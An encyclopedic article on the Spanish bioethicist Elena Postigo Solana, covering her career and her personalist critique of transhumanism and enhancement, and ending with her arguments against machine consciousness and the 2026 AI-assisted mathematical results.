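# Elena Postigo Solana: career and views on transhumanism, human enhancement and AI

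## Education, university posts and the turn to transhumanism

Elena Postigo Solana is a Spanish philosopher and bioethicist who directs the Institute of Bioethics at Universidad Francisco de Vitoria (UFV), a private Catholic university in Madrid. Much of her writing since 2009 concerns transhumanism, a movement whose supporters believe it is possible and desirable to overcome human limits such as ageing and disease through technology. Postigo, a critic of the movement, came to the subject from medical ethics and had taught for more than a decade before publishing a full article on it.

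### Philosophy, bioethics and the personalist school

Postigo took a degree in philosophy and then a doctorate in bioethics at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore, a large Catholic university in Italy. *We analyze, in Inagural Lecture, The Transhumanism and Emerging Challenges*, Universidad Anáhuac's notice of a lecture she gave to the Mexican university's bioethics faculty, describes her doctorate as from the Sacro Cuore "of Milan". The Sacro Cuore has its seat in Milan but its medical faculty in Rome, so the phrase may identify the institution and not the city where she studied. In *Es falaz afirmar que la eutanasia es «muerte digna»*, Sara de la Torre (2019) introduced her as "Doctora en Bioética en la Universidad Francisco de Vitoria", which probably gives her workplace but could be read to mean that the university awarded the degree.

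Bioethics is the study of the ethical questions raised by interventions on human, animal and plant life. The oncologist V. R. Potter coined the word around 1970 for a discipline that would join scientific facts to human values and address the environment as much as medicine. Later writers narrowed the term to health care, but Postigo wants to restore its broader meaning. In *Bioética, Concepciones Antropológicas y Corrientes Actuales* (2024), an older teaching text that Anáhuac reprinted, she gives the definition she teaches her students, in which bioethics also covers future generations and the ecosystem, and bioethicists must look for a workable clinical solution or a suitable law.

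Her method comes from Elio Sgreccia, the Italian priest and later cardinal who built up bioethics at the Sacro Cuore. Sgreccia called the method triangular. To assess a technique of artificial reproduction, for example, the bioethicist starts with the scientific facts about what doctors do, by what means and with what results. The bioethicist then asks what the technique implies for human beings, now and in later generations, and only after that proposes an answer for the clinic or the legislature. Postigo calls the middle stage "anthropological", using the word in its philosophical sense, which refers to an account of what a human being is.

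That account distinguishes personalist bioethics, the school Sgreccia started in the 1980s and to which Postigo belongs. Personalists judge an intervention by whether it respects the person, whom they understand as a unity of body and soul. Following Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, they use "soul" to mean the principle of life in a living body. Postigo holds that, because the body is already the person, a person exists from fertilisation onwards and remains one through sleep, coma or dementia. On this view, human beings have worth simply by existing, whatever they can do. Philosophers call this worth ontological dignity. Sgreccia's school draws four principles from it: respect for physical life, the therapeutic principle (doctors may intervene on a part of the body for the good of the whole), freedom tied to responsibility, and justice tied to solidarity.

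Personalists also believe that human nature has a direction. Postigo gives the example of a hen's egg, which will become a chick and never an elephant. She therefore defines human progress as whatever helps people bring out the potential already in their nature. By this definition, an increase in technical power may or may not count as progress.

Her main opponents hold what she calls the functionalist view of the person, which says that a being is a person because of what it can do, such as reason or choose. She associates this view mainly with the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer's supporters answer that belonging to a species cannot by itself matter morally, and much of the later dispute over transhumanism depends on this older disagreement about embryos and comatose patients. Postigo is also dissatisfied with the "principlism" of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who ask doctors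 to weigh autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. She objects that they do not rank these four principles or offer an account of the human being that would settle conflicts between them.

Her first documented post is at the University of Navarra in Pamplona, where *Bioética y didáctica* (2003) places her in the philosophy department. The paper grew out of a lecture to teachers in August 2000. When she revised the text about a year later, she had taught ethics and the foundations of bioethics to students of medicine, biology, law and philosophy for five years, so she began teaching in about 1996. She recommended making bioethics compulsory for medical and biology students and optional for law and philosophy students.

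She then moved to CEU San Pablo University in Madrid, where by 2009 she was associate professor of bioethics and philosophical anthropology. (Her Spanish title, *profesora adjunta*, is a regular academic rank, not a part-time post as "adjunct" suggests in English.) According to Universidad Anáhuac, she was also CEU's vice-rector for research from 2009 to 2011.

### Oxford, 2007

Postigo dates her interest in transhumanism to a postdoctoral stay in 2007 at the University of Oxford, which then had more of the movement's academic defenders than any other university. In an interview with Universidad Francisco de Vitoria about her most recent book, she said she encountered the debate first-hand at Oxford and made contact with Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, had founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Sandberg, who trained in computational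 neuroscience, also worked at the institute. Savulescu directed the university's centre for practical ethics.

Postigo has said more than once that transhumanists differ a good deal among themselves. In her Anáhuac lecture she identified the movement's three aims as superintelligence, super-wellness and super-longevity. Some of its members look forward to the posthuman, a being whose capacities so far exceed those of present humans that it is no longer clearly human. According to *Objetividad y biomejora humana. La paradoja de lo natural* (2019), Bostrom was president of the World Transhumanist Association, which changed its name to Humanity Plus in 2008.

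Postigo opened her first article on transhumanism, *Transumanesimo e postumano* (2009), with a definition she credits to Bostrom, which holds that there is a moral duty to improve the physical and cognitive capacities of the human species. *Objetividad y biomejora humana. La paradoja de lo natural* gives a milder definition from Bostrom, in which transhumanists promote an interdisciplinary approach to understanding and evaluating the opportunities that technology opens for improving the human condition. A person could accept this second definition without accepting a duty to enhance, and the duty is much easier to attack.

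Enhancement means using technology to raise capacities above the normal or healthy level, whereas therapy restores them. A brain implant that lets a paralysed patient speak again is therapy, but the same implant would be enhancement in a healthy person who wants a better memory. Vaccines blur the line, because they give healthy people a resistance they never had, yet doctors regard them as ordinary medicine. Not everyone who favours enhancement accepts the transhumanist label. Savulescu, for example, has described himself as more of an "enhancer" than a transhumanist.

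According to UFV, Postigo's stay at Oxford changed the questions she asked. She felt it was no longer enough to ask what science can do, and that she also had to consider "what idea of the human being lies behind certain advances". Her earlier work suggests a smaller change. In *Bioética y didáctica* she had already asked whether technological development is necessarily human progress, and answered that nobody could tell without an account of human nature. She worried there about genetic changes to the germline, which descendants inherit, because a scientist who makes them alters whole generations without necessarily intending to. She also predicted that people who called human cloning mad would see some benefit in it ten years later.

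Transhumanism was not one of her subjects before Oxford. It is missing from the model syllabus she drew up in the same article, which runs from the embryo through contraception, conscientious objection and informed consent to brain death and euthanasia. She gave it a short paragraph in the CEU teaching text, as an offshoot of utilitarianism with Bostrom as its leading figure. By the time she spoke to de la Torre in 2019, she was adding genetic manipulation to lengthen life, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and the artificial womb to the traditional questions about the beginning, course and end of life. The Oxford stay therefore seems to have given her a new position to argue against on a question she had been asking for years.

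### Universidad Francisco de Vitoria and the 2021 congress

Postigo moved to Universidad Francisco de Vitoria (UFV) sometime between 2011, when her term as vice-rector at CEU ended, and the spring of 2019, when *Bioethics and Transhumanism from the Perspective of Human Nature* listed UFV as her affiliation. By June 2021 she was directing its Institute of Bioethics. The institute's staff teach and research a bioethics that the university describes as "centered on the person and his inherent dignity", and they also draw on the ethics of care and of virtue. Since October 2021 they have offered an official master's degree with the Jérôme Lejeune Foundation.

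In 2019 Postigo was coordinator of that foundation's chair of bioethics, created in 2008 with Mónica López Barahona as its holder. The foundation is named after the French geneticist who identified the extra chromosome behind Down syndrome and later campaigned against aborting fetuses that carry it. Also in 2019, de la Torre introduced Postigo as a member of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican body that John Paul II set up to study biomedicine and law in the light of Catholic moral teaching. She is a corresponding member, and still had that title in 2026 according to *Pontifical Academy for Life member weighs in on euthanasia*, a news story reposted on rosary.team about her response to a Spanish euthanasia case. She also served with Sgreccia on the editorial committee of the Mexican journal *Medicina y Ética* (2017).

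Postigo works in institutions with a declared Catholic commitment to protecting human life from conception. This doesn't make her arguments better or worse. She insists that bioethics proceeds by reason and can offer grounds for a law that binds believers and unbelievers alike, so it is fair to hold her arguments to that standard.

In February 2020 UFV approved and funded a research project under her direction, "Transhumanism, Posthumanism, Postfeminism", which brought together teachers from several faculties. A few months later María Lacalle, director of the university's Open Reason Institute, asked her to organise a congress on the theme. The institute takes the phrase "open reason" from Pope Benedict XVI and uses it for an attempt to bring the sciences back into conversation with philosophy and theology. Postigo told Miner (2021), in *In transhumanism we have to distinguish science fiction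 from what we will*, that the organisers set up working groups in each faculty to find out which topics interested the staff, and planned the round tables around the answers.

The congress, "Transhumanism: Homo Sapiens or Cyborg?", took place on 17 and 18 June 2021, on campus and online. Universidad Francisco de Vitoria's programme listed Sandberg as the opening speaker, fourteen years after Postigo's stay in Oxford. He was scheduled to speak for an hour on whether transhumanism and posthumanism are reality or fiction. Miner said that Sandberg's positions differed from the host institute's on many issues. Sandberg had said, for example, that he wears a medal with instructions for freezing his body.

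Postigo chaired the first of eight round tables, on the history and philosophy of the movement. The others covered medicine, engineering, the arts, law and politics, the family, sport and gastronomy. The speakers included Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at Málaga who has written two books on transhumanism; Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who works on privacy and AI; and the American legal scholar Carter Snead. The session on the family and bioethics looks more one-sided. Its three speakers included Lacalle and the president of the Lejeune Foundation, and one talk was about the "dissolution" of sexual difference and another about the "dissolution" of the family. Still, a committed transhumanist gave the opening lecture, so the audience heard the case from someone who believes it before they heard the critics.

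UFV closed the project in December 2022 with a special issue of the journal *Cuadernos de Bioética*. The university had already approved a successor project, BioEmerTech, in February 2022. Its members study gene editing, enhancement and interventions on the brain, and aim to propose regulations and protocols for each.

### Publications

Postigo's early publications were on medical ethics. She co-wrote *Vivir y morir con dignidad* (2002), a book on the fundamental themes of bioethics in a plural society, with A. M. González and S. Aulestiarte. She published the article on teaching in 2003 and a chapter on embryo selection in 2004.

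Postigo Solana's first full treatment of transhumanism was *Transumanesimo e postumano*, a sixteen-page article in Italian published in *Medicina e Morale* in 2009. It covers the movement's theoretical principles and their consequences for bioethics. *Bioethics and Transhumanism from the Perspective of Human Nature* (2019), published in *Arbor*, the journal of Spain's national research council, traces changes in the concept of human nature and then discusses enhancement. *Transhumanismo, mejoramiento humano y desafíos bioéticos de las tecnologías emergentes* (2021), published in *Cuadernos de Bioética*, sets out the main ethical problems she expects new technologies to raise this century. In *Naturaleza humana y transhumanismo* (2022), published in the philosophy journal *Pensamiento*, she returned to describing human nature.

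Her most recent book, *Bioética y bioderecho ante los desafíos de las tecnologías emergentes* (Tirant lo Blanch), is a collective volume she coordinated on the ethical and legal problems that new technologies raise. Its contributors include scientists, doctors, lawyers, philosophers and theologians writing on gene editing, neurotechnology and the law that might govern both. In an undated interview about the book, published by Universidad Francisco de Vitoria, she rejects the idea of bioethics as a containment wall against science. She had objected to the same image in almost the same words in her 2003 article for teachers.

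## Her case against the transhumanist account of human beings

### What transhumanists propose

Postigo argues most often with Nick Bostrom, whose definition of transhumanism she quotes in 2009 and 2019. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the movement as an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. Its supporters believe that human nature can be improved, and they hope for longer healthy lives, greater physical and intellectual capacities, and more control over moods. They think adults should decide which technologies to use on themselves, a right Bostrom calls morphological freedom, and parents should normally decide which reproductive technologies to use when having children.

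Such changes might eventually produce posthumans. In the 2005 article, they could stay healthy indefinitely, think far better than anyone alive today, control their emotions and perhaps have senses that people now lack. Postigo Solana attributes a more exact description to Bostrom, in which a posthuman can expect to live more than 500 years, has twice the maximum cognitive capacity of a present-day human and does not suffer psychologically. A "transhuman" is someone partway to becoming posthuman.

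Savulescu makes a stronger claim in the journal *Gazeta de Antropología*: "Not only can we enhance, we should enhance." In *New breeds of humans* (2005), he argues that anyone who accepts a duty to treat and prevent disease must also accept a duty to enhance people insofar as this promotes their well-being. He denies that this is eugenics and says that it expresses human nature, since "to be human is to strive to be better".

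Postigo treats the duty to enhance as part of transhumanism. But she reprints the Transhumanist Declaration, whose signatories claim only a moral right to enhancement for those who want it. They also warn that advanced technology could lead to a war or disaster that wipes out intelligent life, which is hard to reconcile with her charge that transhumanists have a dogmatic faith in science.

### The argument of 2009

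In *Transumanesimo e postumano*, Postigo Solana criticizes the account of the human being that she thinks underlies transhumanist enhancements, rather than the ethics of particular enhancements. She objects that transhumanists take this account for granted. She presents it as a series of reductions and then asks what it means for human dignity.

The first reduces the human being to matter. Postigo traces it to David Hume and later empiricists, and to Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the eighteenth-century French physician who described man as a machine. She sees the cyborg, part organism and part device, as an updated version of La Mettrie's machine. A purely material human being has no built-in purpose, so nobody can learn from human nature how to live. She says transhumanists reinforce this conclusion by appealing to the "naturalistic fallacy", the supposed error of deriving values from facts.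 People must then choose their own ends or go by what is useful.

Postigo objects that these writers dismiss Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant without argument and never accept the burden of proof. That may be fair to some of them, but it does not show that nature has purposes, and her own evidence is weak. She observes that people with serious illnesses can be happy and that friendship and love make people happier than anything material, and she takes this as some proof that we are not only matter. A materialist can agree about friendship and still think it depends wholly on the body. She also sums up her opponents' view in the Latin tag *ens est percipi*, which echoes the motto of George Berkeley, a philosopher who denied that matter exists.

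The second reduction identifies the mind with connections between neurons. If it were right, scientists who fully understood the brain would fully understand the human being, and "personality pills" might remove shyness. Postigo replies that nobody has proved it. Scientists cannot yet translate every mental state into a state of the brain, so an empiricist who claims that the mind is just these connections goes beyond the evidence. She also borrows an argument from the physicist Roger Penrose about the limits of computers. Her reply shows that the question is open, but not that her own account of body and soul is true.

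The third reduction limits the person to the exercise of reason, as functionalism does. Postigo describes this as the end of a slide in modern philosophy from being to acting. On this view, embryos, fetuses, people with severe mental disabilities and people in a coma no longer count as persons, while some apes and perhaps some machines do.

On this account, dignity also depends on abilities. Postigo argues that either people have dignity simply as human beings, or somebody confers it on them and can also withhold it. She cites the Nazi T4 programme, whose organisers had disabled people killed as "lives not worth living". She adds that equal rights make no sense unless everyone shares a nature that has value in itself. She accepts autonomy and quality of life as secondary meanings of dignity.

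This part of the article carries more weight than the rest, and it depends little on the first two reductions. Postigo herself traces the equation of the person with reasoning to Descartes, who believed in an immaterial soul, and a materialist could hold that every living human being has equal worth. Whether materialism is true therefore does not settle whether the comatose patient has the same worth as other people.

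Postigo concludes that transhumanism is an anti-humanism, although transhumanists present themselves as heirs of humanism, because reaching the posthuman involves "the abolition of man", a phrase she takes from the title of a book by C. S. Lewis. She writes that transhumanists discard weak and fragile people as worthless, when the fragility of the body is a mark of human greatness. She thinks the project as a whole is an unachievable utopia, but she is alarmed by the part already under way, above all the selection of embryos and the abortion of fetuses with abnormalities.

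### Three conceptions of human nature

The 2009 article is mostly about what human beings are not. Postigo Solana says more about what they are in an article she submitted to *Arbor* in September 2015, which was published in 2019. There she borrows a classification of views of human nature from the Spanish personalist J. M. Burgos. Naturalists identify human nature with matter, genes or neurons, and she places most transhumanists among them. Other philosophers hold that people make their own nature through culture or, as Jean-Paul Sartre thought, through free choice. She blames this view for the functionalist idea of the person. The classical conception has an older version, from Aristotle and Aquinas, and a personalist one that adds ideas from phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience.

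She prefers the personalist version because it allows for both what is constant in human beings and what changes. On this view, people have inclinations they did not choose, such as to stay alive, eat, think and look for the truth. These inclinations give them a general direction, and they use practical reason to work out what is good in each situation. Human nature is therefore given but unfinished, and people partly direct it themselves.

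Postigo calls the view she opposes "liquid nature". The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that people in early modern times changed their institutions to make them more stable, whereas people now change them to make the next change easier. Postigo finds the same attitude towards the body. In the older view, biology was the ground on which a person built a life, but for transhumanists, she says, it has become a kind of ornamental overhang. Since she also considers human nature dynamic, the dispute is over whether anything in it can guide people in choosing which changes to make, rather than over whether it changes at all.

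Postigo thinks transhumanists deny this, and calls the denial a "de-teleologisation" of nature, from *telos*, the Greek word for an end or goal. Rodríguez Comellas shares most of her criticisms but disagrees with her on this point in a 2026 article, *La patologización de la condición humana*. He follows the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who sees a "crypto-Aristotelian" tendency in transhumanism because its supporters reject natural ends but treat present human beings as incomplete and the posthuman as their proper fulfilment. Savulescu's remark that to be human is to strive to be better fits this reading. Transhumanists can deny that nature sets any ends and still have an ideal of their own. But if they have one, "liquid" is a misleading word for the change they want, because that change is directed towards a goal.

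The *Arbor* article also gives a history of equal dignity. In Aristotle's world, Postigo Solana argues, people achieved a fully human life by exercising virtue in the city, which left out slaves and barbarians. Christian thinkers placed human perfection in a City of God beyond this world, and could therefore say that everyone has dignity before doing anything. In an endnote she says that the foundations of dignity become shaky without this relation between the world and what lies beyond it, which may leave an unbeliever wondering what basis for dignity remains. The 2009 dilemma about who confers dignity does not mention God, so it is the better argument for persuading both believers and unbelievers.

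### Whether transhumanism needs materialism

Little in the 2005 article depends on materialism. Bostrom argues that nature's gifts are "sometimes poisoned". Cancer, malaria and dementia are natural, and human nature is also a source of murder and torture. People already refuse some of these gifts and may reasonably refuse others. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul could accept this argument and take a drug that slowed ageing for the same reason they would take a vaccine.

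Uploading, the proposal to copy a person's mind from the brain to a computer, does need a theory of mind. In *La función ideológica del transhumanismo y algunos de sus presupuestos*, Diéguez (2020) lists the assumptions he finds most often among transhumanists, though he warns that not all transhumanists hold every one. Many treat the mind as information and the body as a dispensable support for it, a view he compares with Gnosticism, an ancient religious current whose followers wanted to free the spirit from the flesh. His criticism is almost the opposite of Postigo's first charge, because people who think they can do without the body do not believe that a human being is simply a body. She comes closer to his view in her 2022 article, where she says that transhumanists alternate between treating the human being as a mechanism and as consciousness alone.

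She could make a better reply, that "improvement is good" means very little until someone explains what counts as an improvement. In 2009 she asked whether the word had only a biological meaning or also a moral one, and who would set the standard. Bostrom would let individuals decide, which is plausible for adults but harder to defend when parents choose their children's genes. He answers that leaving the genes to chance would be no better, and that health, intelligence and self-control open more paths in life than they block. So he relies on a view of what is good for human beings, although it is modest and Postigo could accept much of it.

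Postigo and Bostrom are closer on dignity than her footnotes suggest. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, in particular an inalienable right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have in very different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have both, since dignity consists in "what we are and what we have the potential to become" and not in ancestry. He also argues that this would not take dignity from anyone else, because when Western societies extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, the people who already had it did not lose it. Postigo cites this article without answering it. She says in the same note that another of his essays excludes the ontological meaning of dignity, but the inalienable status he describes here is close to what she means by ontological dignity.

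She could still ask what the status is based on. Bostrom suggests deciding the cases of fetuses, late-stage Alzheimer's patients and the brain dead separately from those of modified humans. For Postigo, fetuses and such patients are the cases that test a theory of dignity. He also writes of status that societies have "accorded", which they could then withdraw. Bostrom could reply that societies were belatedly recognising a status that women and the poor had always had. He would then have to explain the basis of that status, and if potential is part of it, embryos might qualify.

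These arguments do not count against posthumans as such, because if human beings have worth simply by existing, their enhanced descendants would presumably have it too. Postigo does ask who would decide the rights of humans and posthumans if they lived side by side, and she cites Francis Fukuyama's warning that transhumanism undermines the equality that democracies depend on. Bostrom answers that peaceful societies already include people who differ greatly in strength and intelligence, and that their laws protect the weak without making everyone equally able. Postigo's belief in equal dignity is a reason to want such laws, but it does not show that they would fail.

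### Whether enhancement can change human nature

Postigo returned to the subject in a May 2019 talk at Comillas University, which became her 2022 article. She now calls it naive to think that people with more and better capacities would stop being human. People already fly, visit the deep sea and see through solid objects with X-rays. An archaeologist who scans the ground for buried buildings is still human, and would remain so with the scanner inside her body. Such changes are "accidental" in the philosophical sense, meaning they alter what a thing has, not what it is. Postigo holds that a human being stays human as long as he or she comes from human parents.

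Bostrom uses a similar example. He says that people who read, use telephones and live three times as long might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet they have not lost their moral status. He concludes that human nature can change, and Postigo concludes that it cannot. They disagree partly because he uses "human nature" to mean the whole way people live, including their technology, while she uses it to mean whatever makes them human.

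Her position that no implant can end human nature is difficult to reconcile with her 2009 warning about the "abolition" of the human being. Perhaps "abolition" referred to individuals. The route to the posthuman that she described in 2009 included discarding embryos and aborting fetuses, and in her view each of those acts kills someone, whatever happens to human nature. Or she may have been condemning the aim rather than predicting the result, since a wish to leave humanity behind can express contempt for people as they are even if nobody can fulfil it. The *Arbor* article supports this second reading, because she calls liquid nature a "fallacious belief" there. Either reading makes her consistent, but she must then give up the simplest objection to enhancement, that it is wrong because it changes what human beings are.

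In 2022, Postigo Solana says that the real issue is the ethics of human action, not a supposed change in human nature. Her objection therefore rests on harm to life, freedom and justice, including harm to future generations, and she judges interventions one by one. Ontological dignity still matters because it determines who can be harmed. For example, laboratory staff who discard an embryo kill a person on her view, but not on that of her functionalist opponents.

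In the 2022 article, Postigo also argues that every liberty the state grants as a legal right brings more legislation, which leaves people less free. This is her reply to some defenders of enhancement, who think they are asking the state to leave them alone. She gives no example of a law on enhancement that has had this effect. She also says that Thomas Hobbes wanted an artificial state, and that radical transhumanists would go further and make the citizens artificial and docile too.

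Her new position is also hard to reconcile with her personalism. She quotes the Spanish philosopher Julián Marías, who could imagine a human life in the body of a bird or an octopus, and she concludes that the body is not decisive in defining human nature. Personalists normally say that the body is the person. She could answer that people need a body but not a particular kind of body, though she would then have little reason to protect the present human body for its own sake.

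Descent is also a doubtful test of whether someone is human. Everyone alive descends from animals that were not human, so descent from one kind of being does not guarantee belonging to that kind. In November 2025 Diéguez told Catalán, in *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*, that genetic engineers with safe technology could create people able to have children only with others like themselves. He would call them a posthuman species, though by Postigo's rule they would be human.

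Diéguez, a speaker at her 2021 congress, rejects the idea of a fixed human nature that sets moral limits. He argues that human beings evolved and will go on evolving, and that other apes solve problems by inference much as people do, so not even reason is exclusively human. The review *El transhumanismo desde una perspectiva orteguiana* connects his view with José Ortega y Gasset's saying that man has no nature, only history, and contrasts it with that of Alfredo Marcos, who defends the notion of human nature. Diéguez's criticism counts more against those who base dignity on the human genome than against Postigo, who by 2022 did not tie human nature to any particular body. They still differ over limits. Postigo does not regard the dignity of an embryo as open to revision, whereas Diéguez told Catalán that societies need agreed criteria for enhancement but must be able to revise them, because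 nobody knows the moral ideals of future generations.

Other Spanish writers have drawn on her work more than they have critically examined it. In *Interrogantes abiertos por el post-humanismo y la originalidad personal*, Barraca Mairal (2022) calls her a leading expert and uses her survey of the movement to define its radical wing, whose members want to surpass human nature. Like her, he doubts that a human being could stop being human altogether.

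Diéguez supports Postigo's charge that transhumanism is anti-humanist. He expects that people will eventually have to choose between working for the human and working for the posthuman, and says that transhumanists are in effect asking our species to surrender. His argument does not rely on natural ends, an immaterial side to the person or a fixed human nature, so a reader could reject all three of Postigo's reductions and still accept her charge.

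## Whether a machine could think, be conscious or be a person

Postigo discusses machine minds in short passages of her writing on transhumanism and in an interview. Between 2009 and 2021 she gave three different reasons why a computer could not match the human mind. These reasons mix two questions: whether machines can do what people do when they think, and whether a machine could be aware of anything. AI has improved enormously since then, but that is better evidence of what machines can do than of whether they are aware.

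### Penrose and the limits of algorithms

In one sentence in 2009, Postigo Solana reported Penrose's view that a computer can reason only by algorithm, whereas the human brain is open to improvisation, the unexpected and the chaotic, and is therefore creative. An algorithm is a list of exact steps that someone can follow without understanding them. Penrose based his argument on a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

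Gödel studied formal systems, which derive theorems from axioms by fixed rules. He considered systems that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and consistent, meaning that they never prove both a statement and its denial. By numbering every formula, he constructed an arithmetical sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system could prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which is the denial of G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true. Gödel also showed that no such system can prove its own consistency.

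Penrose asks us to suppose that some algorithm, F, produces everything mathematicians can prove. If they studied F, they could write down its Gödel sentence and see that it is true, although F cannot prove it. This would contradict the supposition that F accounts for everything they can prove. The same reasoning applies to any other algorithm, so Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not algorithmic.

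The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made early on, is that the Gödel sentence is true only if F is consistent. F cannot prove its own consistency, but human beings cannot establish theirs either. Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years on a system of logic that Bertrand Russell found to be inconsistent in 1902. Mathematicians can prove only that *if* F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove that too. It's also possible that people think using an algorithm too complicated for them ever to write down. Most logicians who have discussed Penrose's argument reject it for reasons like these.

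Even a sound version of the argument would not establish Postigo's conclusion. Penrose believes that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, but he does not infer that the mind is immaterial. Engineers might be able to build a mind from a device that uses the same physics. Gödel's theorem also has no bearing on improvisation or chaos. A program can draw random numbers, and weather forecasters compute chaotic systems every day.

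In the same article she asks what would stop us from making an artificial human, like the replicants in the film *Blade Runner*, if we were only matter and one day fully understood how we work. She intends this as an awkward consequence of materialism, but many materialists would accept it.

### Zubiri and awareness

In her May 2019 talk, published in 2022, Postigo relied instead on the Spanish philosopher Xavier Zubiri. In Zubiri's example, an animal feels heat as a stimulus, a signal to move away. A person feels the same heat but also grasps it as something that is hot, whether or not anyone reacts to it. Zubiri calls this *de suyo*, roughly "in its own right". People then compare, infer and calculate about things they have already taken to be real.

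Postigo Solana therefore describes human intelligence as a *darse cuenta*, a noticing, and denies that it consists of taking in and rearranging data. She connects it with our relative freedom from instinct, since a creature with no fixed response can notice something before deciding what to do about it. Zubiri criticized the view she rejects as the "logification" of intelligence. By her account, the founders of modern science rejected Aristotle's physics but kept his idea of reason as a logical procedure, Kant never questioned that idea, and the baroque fascination with automata strengthened it. She says that transhumanists who expect to get intelligence from a sequence of "orders, impulses or synapses" have inherited the idea without examining it. Her criticism of Aristotle here is odd, because in 2009 she complained that transhumanists ignored him.

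She adds that finding the truth about something differs from finding a way to manipulate it. AI researchers can build useful models of the mind, but she thinks they are wrong to treat such a model as an account of what people are.

The Zubiri argument is more durable than the one from Penrose, because it does not require machines to fail at any task. Its weakness is that the order of events in experience may not be the order in which the brain produces them. Someone who recognises a friend's face notices no calculation, though the visual system has done a great deal of processing by then. Awareness could come first for the person and still be the result of a process. By including synapses in her list, Postigo makes clear that she would reject this, but Zubiri's description of experience does not rule it out. Her talk of logic also fits older AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand,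 better than neural networks, which learn from examples. (A neural network is still an algorithm in Penrose's wider sense.)

### Simulation

Miner asked her in June 2021 whether a human construct such as a cyborg could have emotions, feelings or even consciousness. In the English text, she answered that machines could never have a "conscience". She probably meant consciousness, since the question was about that and the Spanish word *conciencia* covers both. She thought people could simulate human intelligence, but "could hardly simulate a creative process or an emotion". She explained that a materialist would place a human being and a sufficiently perfected robot on one continuous scale, while a Christian humanist sees them as completely different, because only the human being is spiritual and "has a life principle in itself".

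She doubts that machines can imitate creativity, and she is certain that they cannot be conscious. She bases that certainty on her account of the human being, not on anything about computers. Believers have further reasons to share it, though unbelievers would need a different argument. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, recalls the Christian view that the gift of intelligence is essential to the creation of human beings in God's image.

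The "life principle" might supply one, but it excludes less than Postigo suggests. In Aristotle's scheme every living thing has such a principle, even a plant, so an organism that engineers assembled from living cells would presumably have one too, though a laptop does not. In the same interview, Postigo mentions "a robot with organic cells" as something that does not yet exist, and leaves its status open.

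Postigo made all three statements before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She restated her position in *Bioética y persona ante las tecnologías emergentes* (Postigo Solana, 2025), writing that AI is algorithmic and can simulate logical processes but cannot replicate human creativity, "intrinsic intentionality", emotion or the dimension of mystery in human beings. She also rejected the idea that human intelligence can be wholly reduced to that of an information-processing machine. She submitted the article in August 2025, nine months before the first of the mathematical results described below.

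Intrinsic intentionality is the important addition. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a thought is about something, and it is intrinsic when it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A traveller's worry about missing a train has it, whereas the words in a railway timetable are about trains only because people read them that way. If an AI system's output is like the timetable, all of it could be correct without the system meaning anything by it.

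### Why a machine might have a mind

Miner introduced the interview with Anders Sandberg's prediction that machines will soon do everything the human brain does. The philosophical case for machine minds rests on functionalism, a thesis about what mental states are, and does not depend on this forecast. The thesis is separate from the functionalist view of the person, so someone can accept it and still hold that embryos and coma patients are persons.

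Functionalists hold that a state is pain because of its role. Injury causes it, and it leads the creature to nurse the wound and avoid whatever did the damage. An octopus probably feels pain, though its nervous system is very unlike ours. If minds do not require our particular arrangement of nerve tissue, functionalists see no good reason why they should require nerve tissue at all.

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers supports this with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with a chip that receives and sends exactly the same signals, then replace the others one by one until her whole brain is electronic. At every stage she talks and acts as before, and still says that tomatoes look bright red. If her experience had been fading all along, she would be badly mistaken about her own mind without any fault in her reasoning. If it had vanished suddenly, replacing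 a single neuron would have ended it. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe, and concludes that a machine with the right organisation would be conscious. The argument does not settle whether present computers are conscious, because they may be organised quite differently from a brain.

In a shorter argument, a contributor to Telos, the Telefónica foundation's magazine, remarks that the human brain can count as a universal Turing machine, a device able to run any algorithm. This is roughly true if the person has a pencil and enough paper to work through the steps. But it gives no reason to think that everything the brain does is algorithmic, which is the claim Penrose and Postigo deny.

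The best reply available to her comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who argued that a simulation of understanding need not understand anything, just as a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. But some simulations do the thing they simulate. A program that simulates adding two numbers has added them, and the same seems true of proving a theorem. Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether feeling pain is more like addition or more like a storm.

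### Creativity after the mathematics of 2026

Arana (2026) writes that nobody now seriously doubts that people have built intelligent machines, and that this success has exposed an ambiguity. Calling a machine intelligent may mean that it solves hard problems or that it understands what it is doing. Mathematics is a clean test of problem-solving because a proof is right or wrong whoever produces it.

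In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

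The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, formulas that use only addition and multiplication. The conjecture is that if a certain test shows such a map is reversible close to every point, another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped produce a counterexample in three dimensions, which makes the conjecture false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify and that nobody would be likely to find it by brute force.

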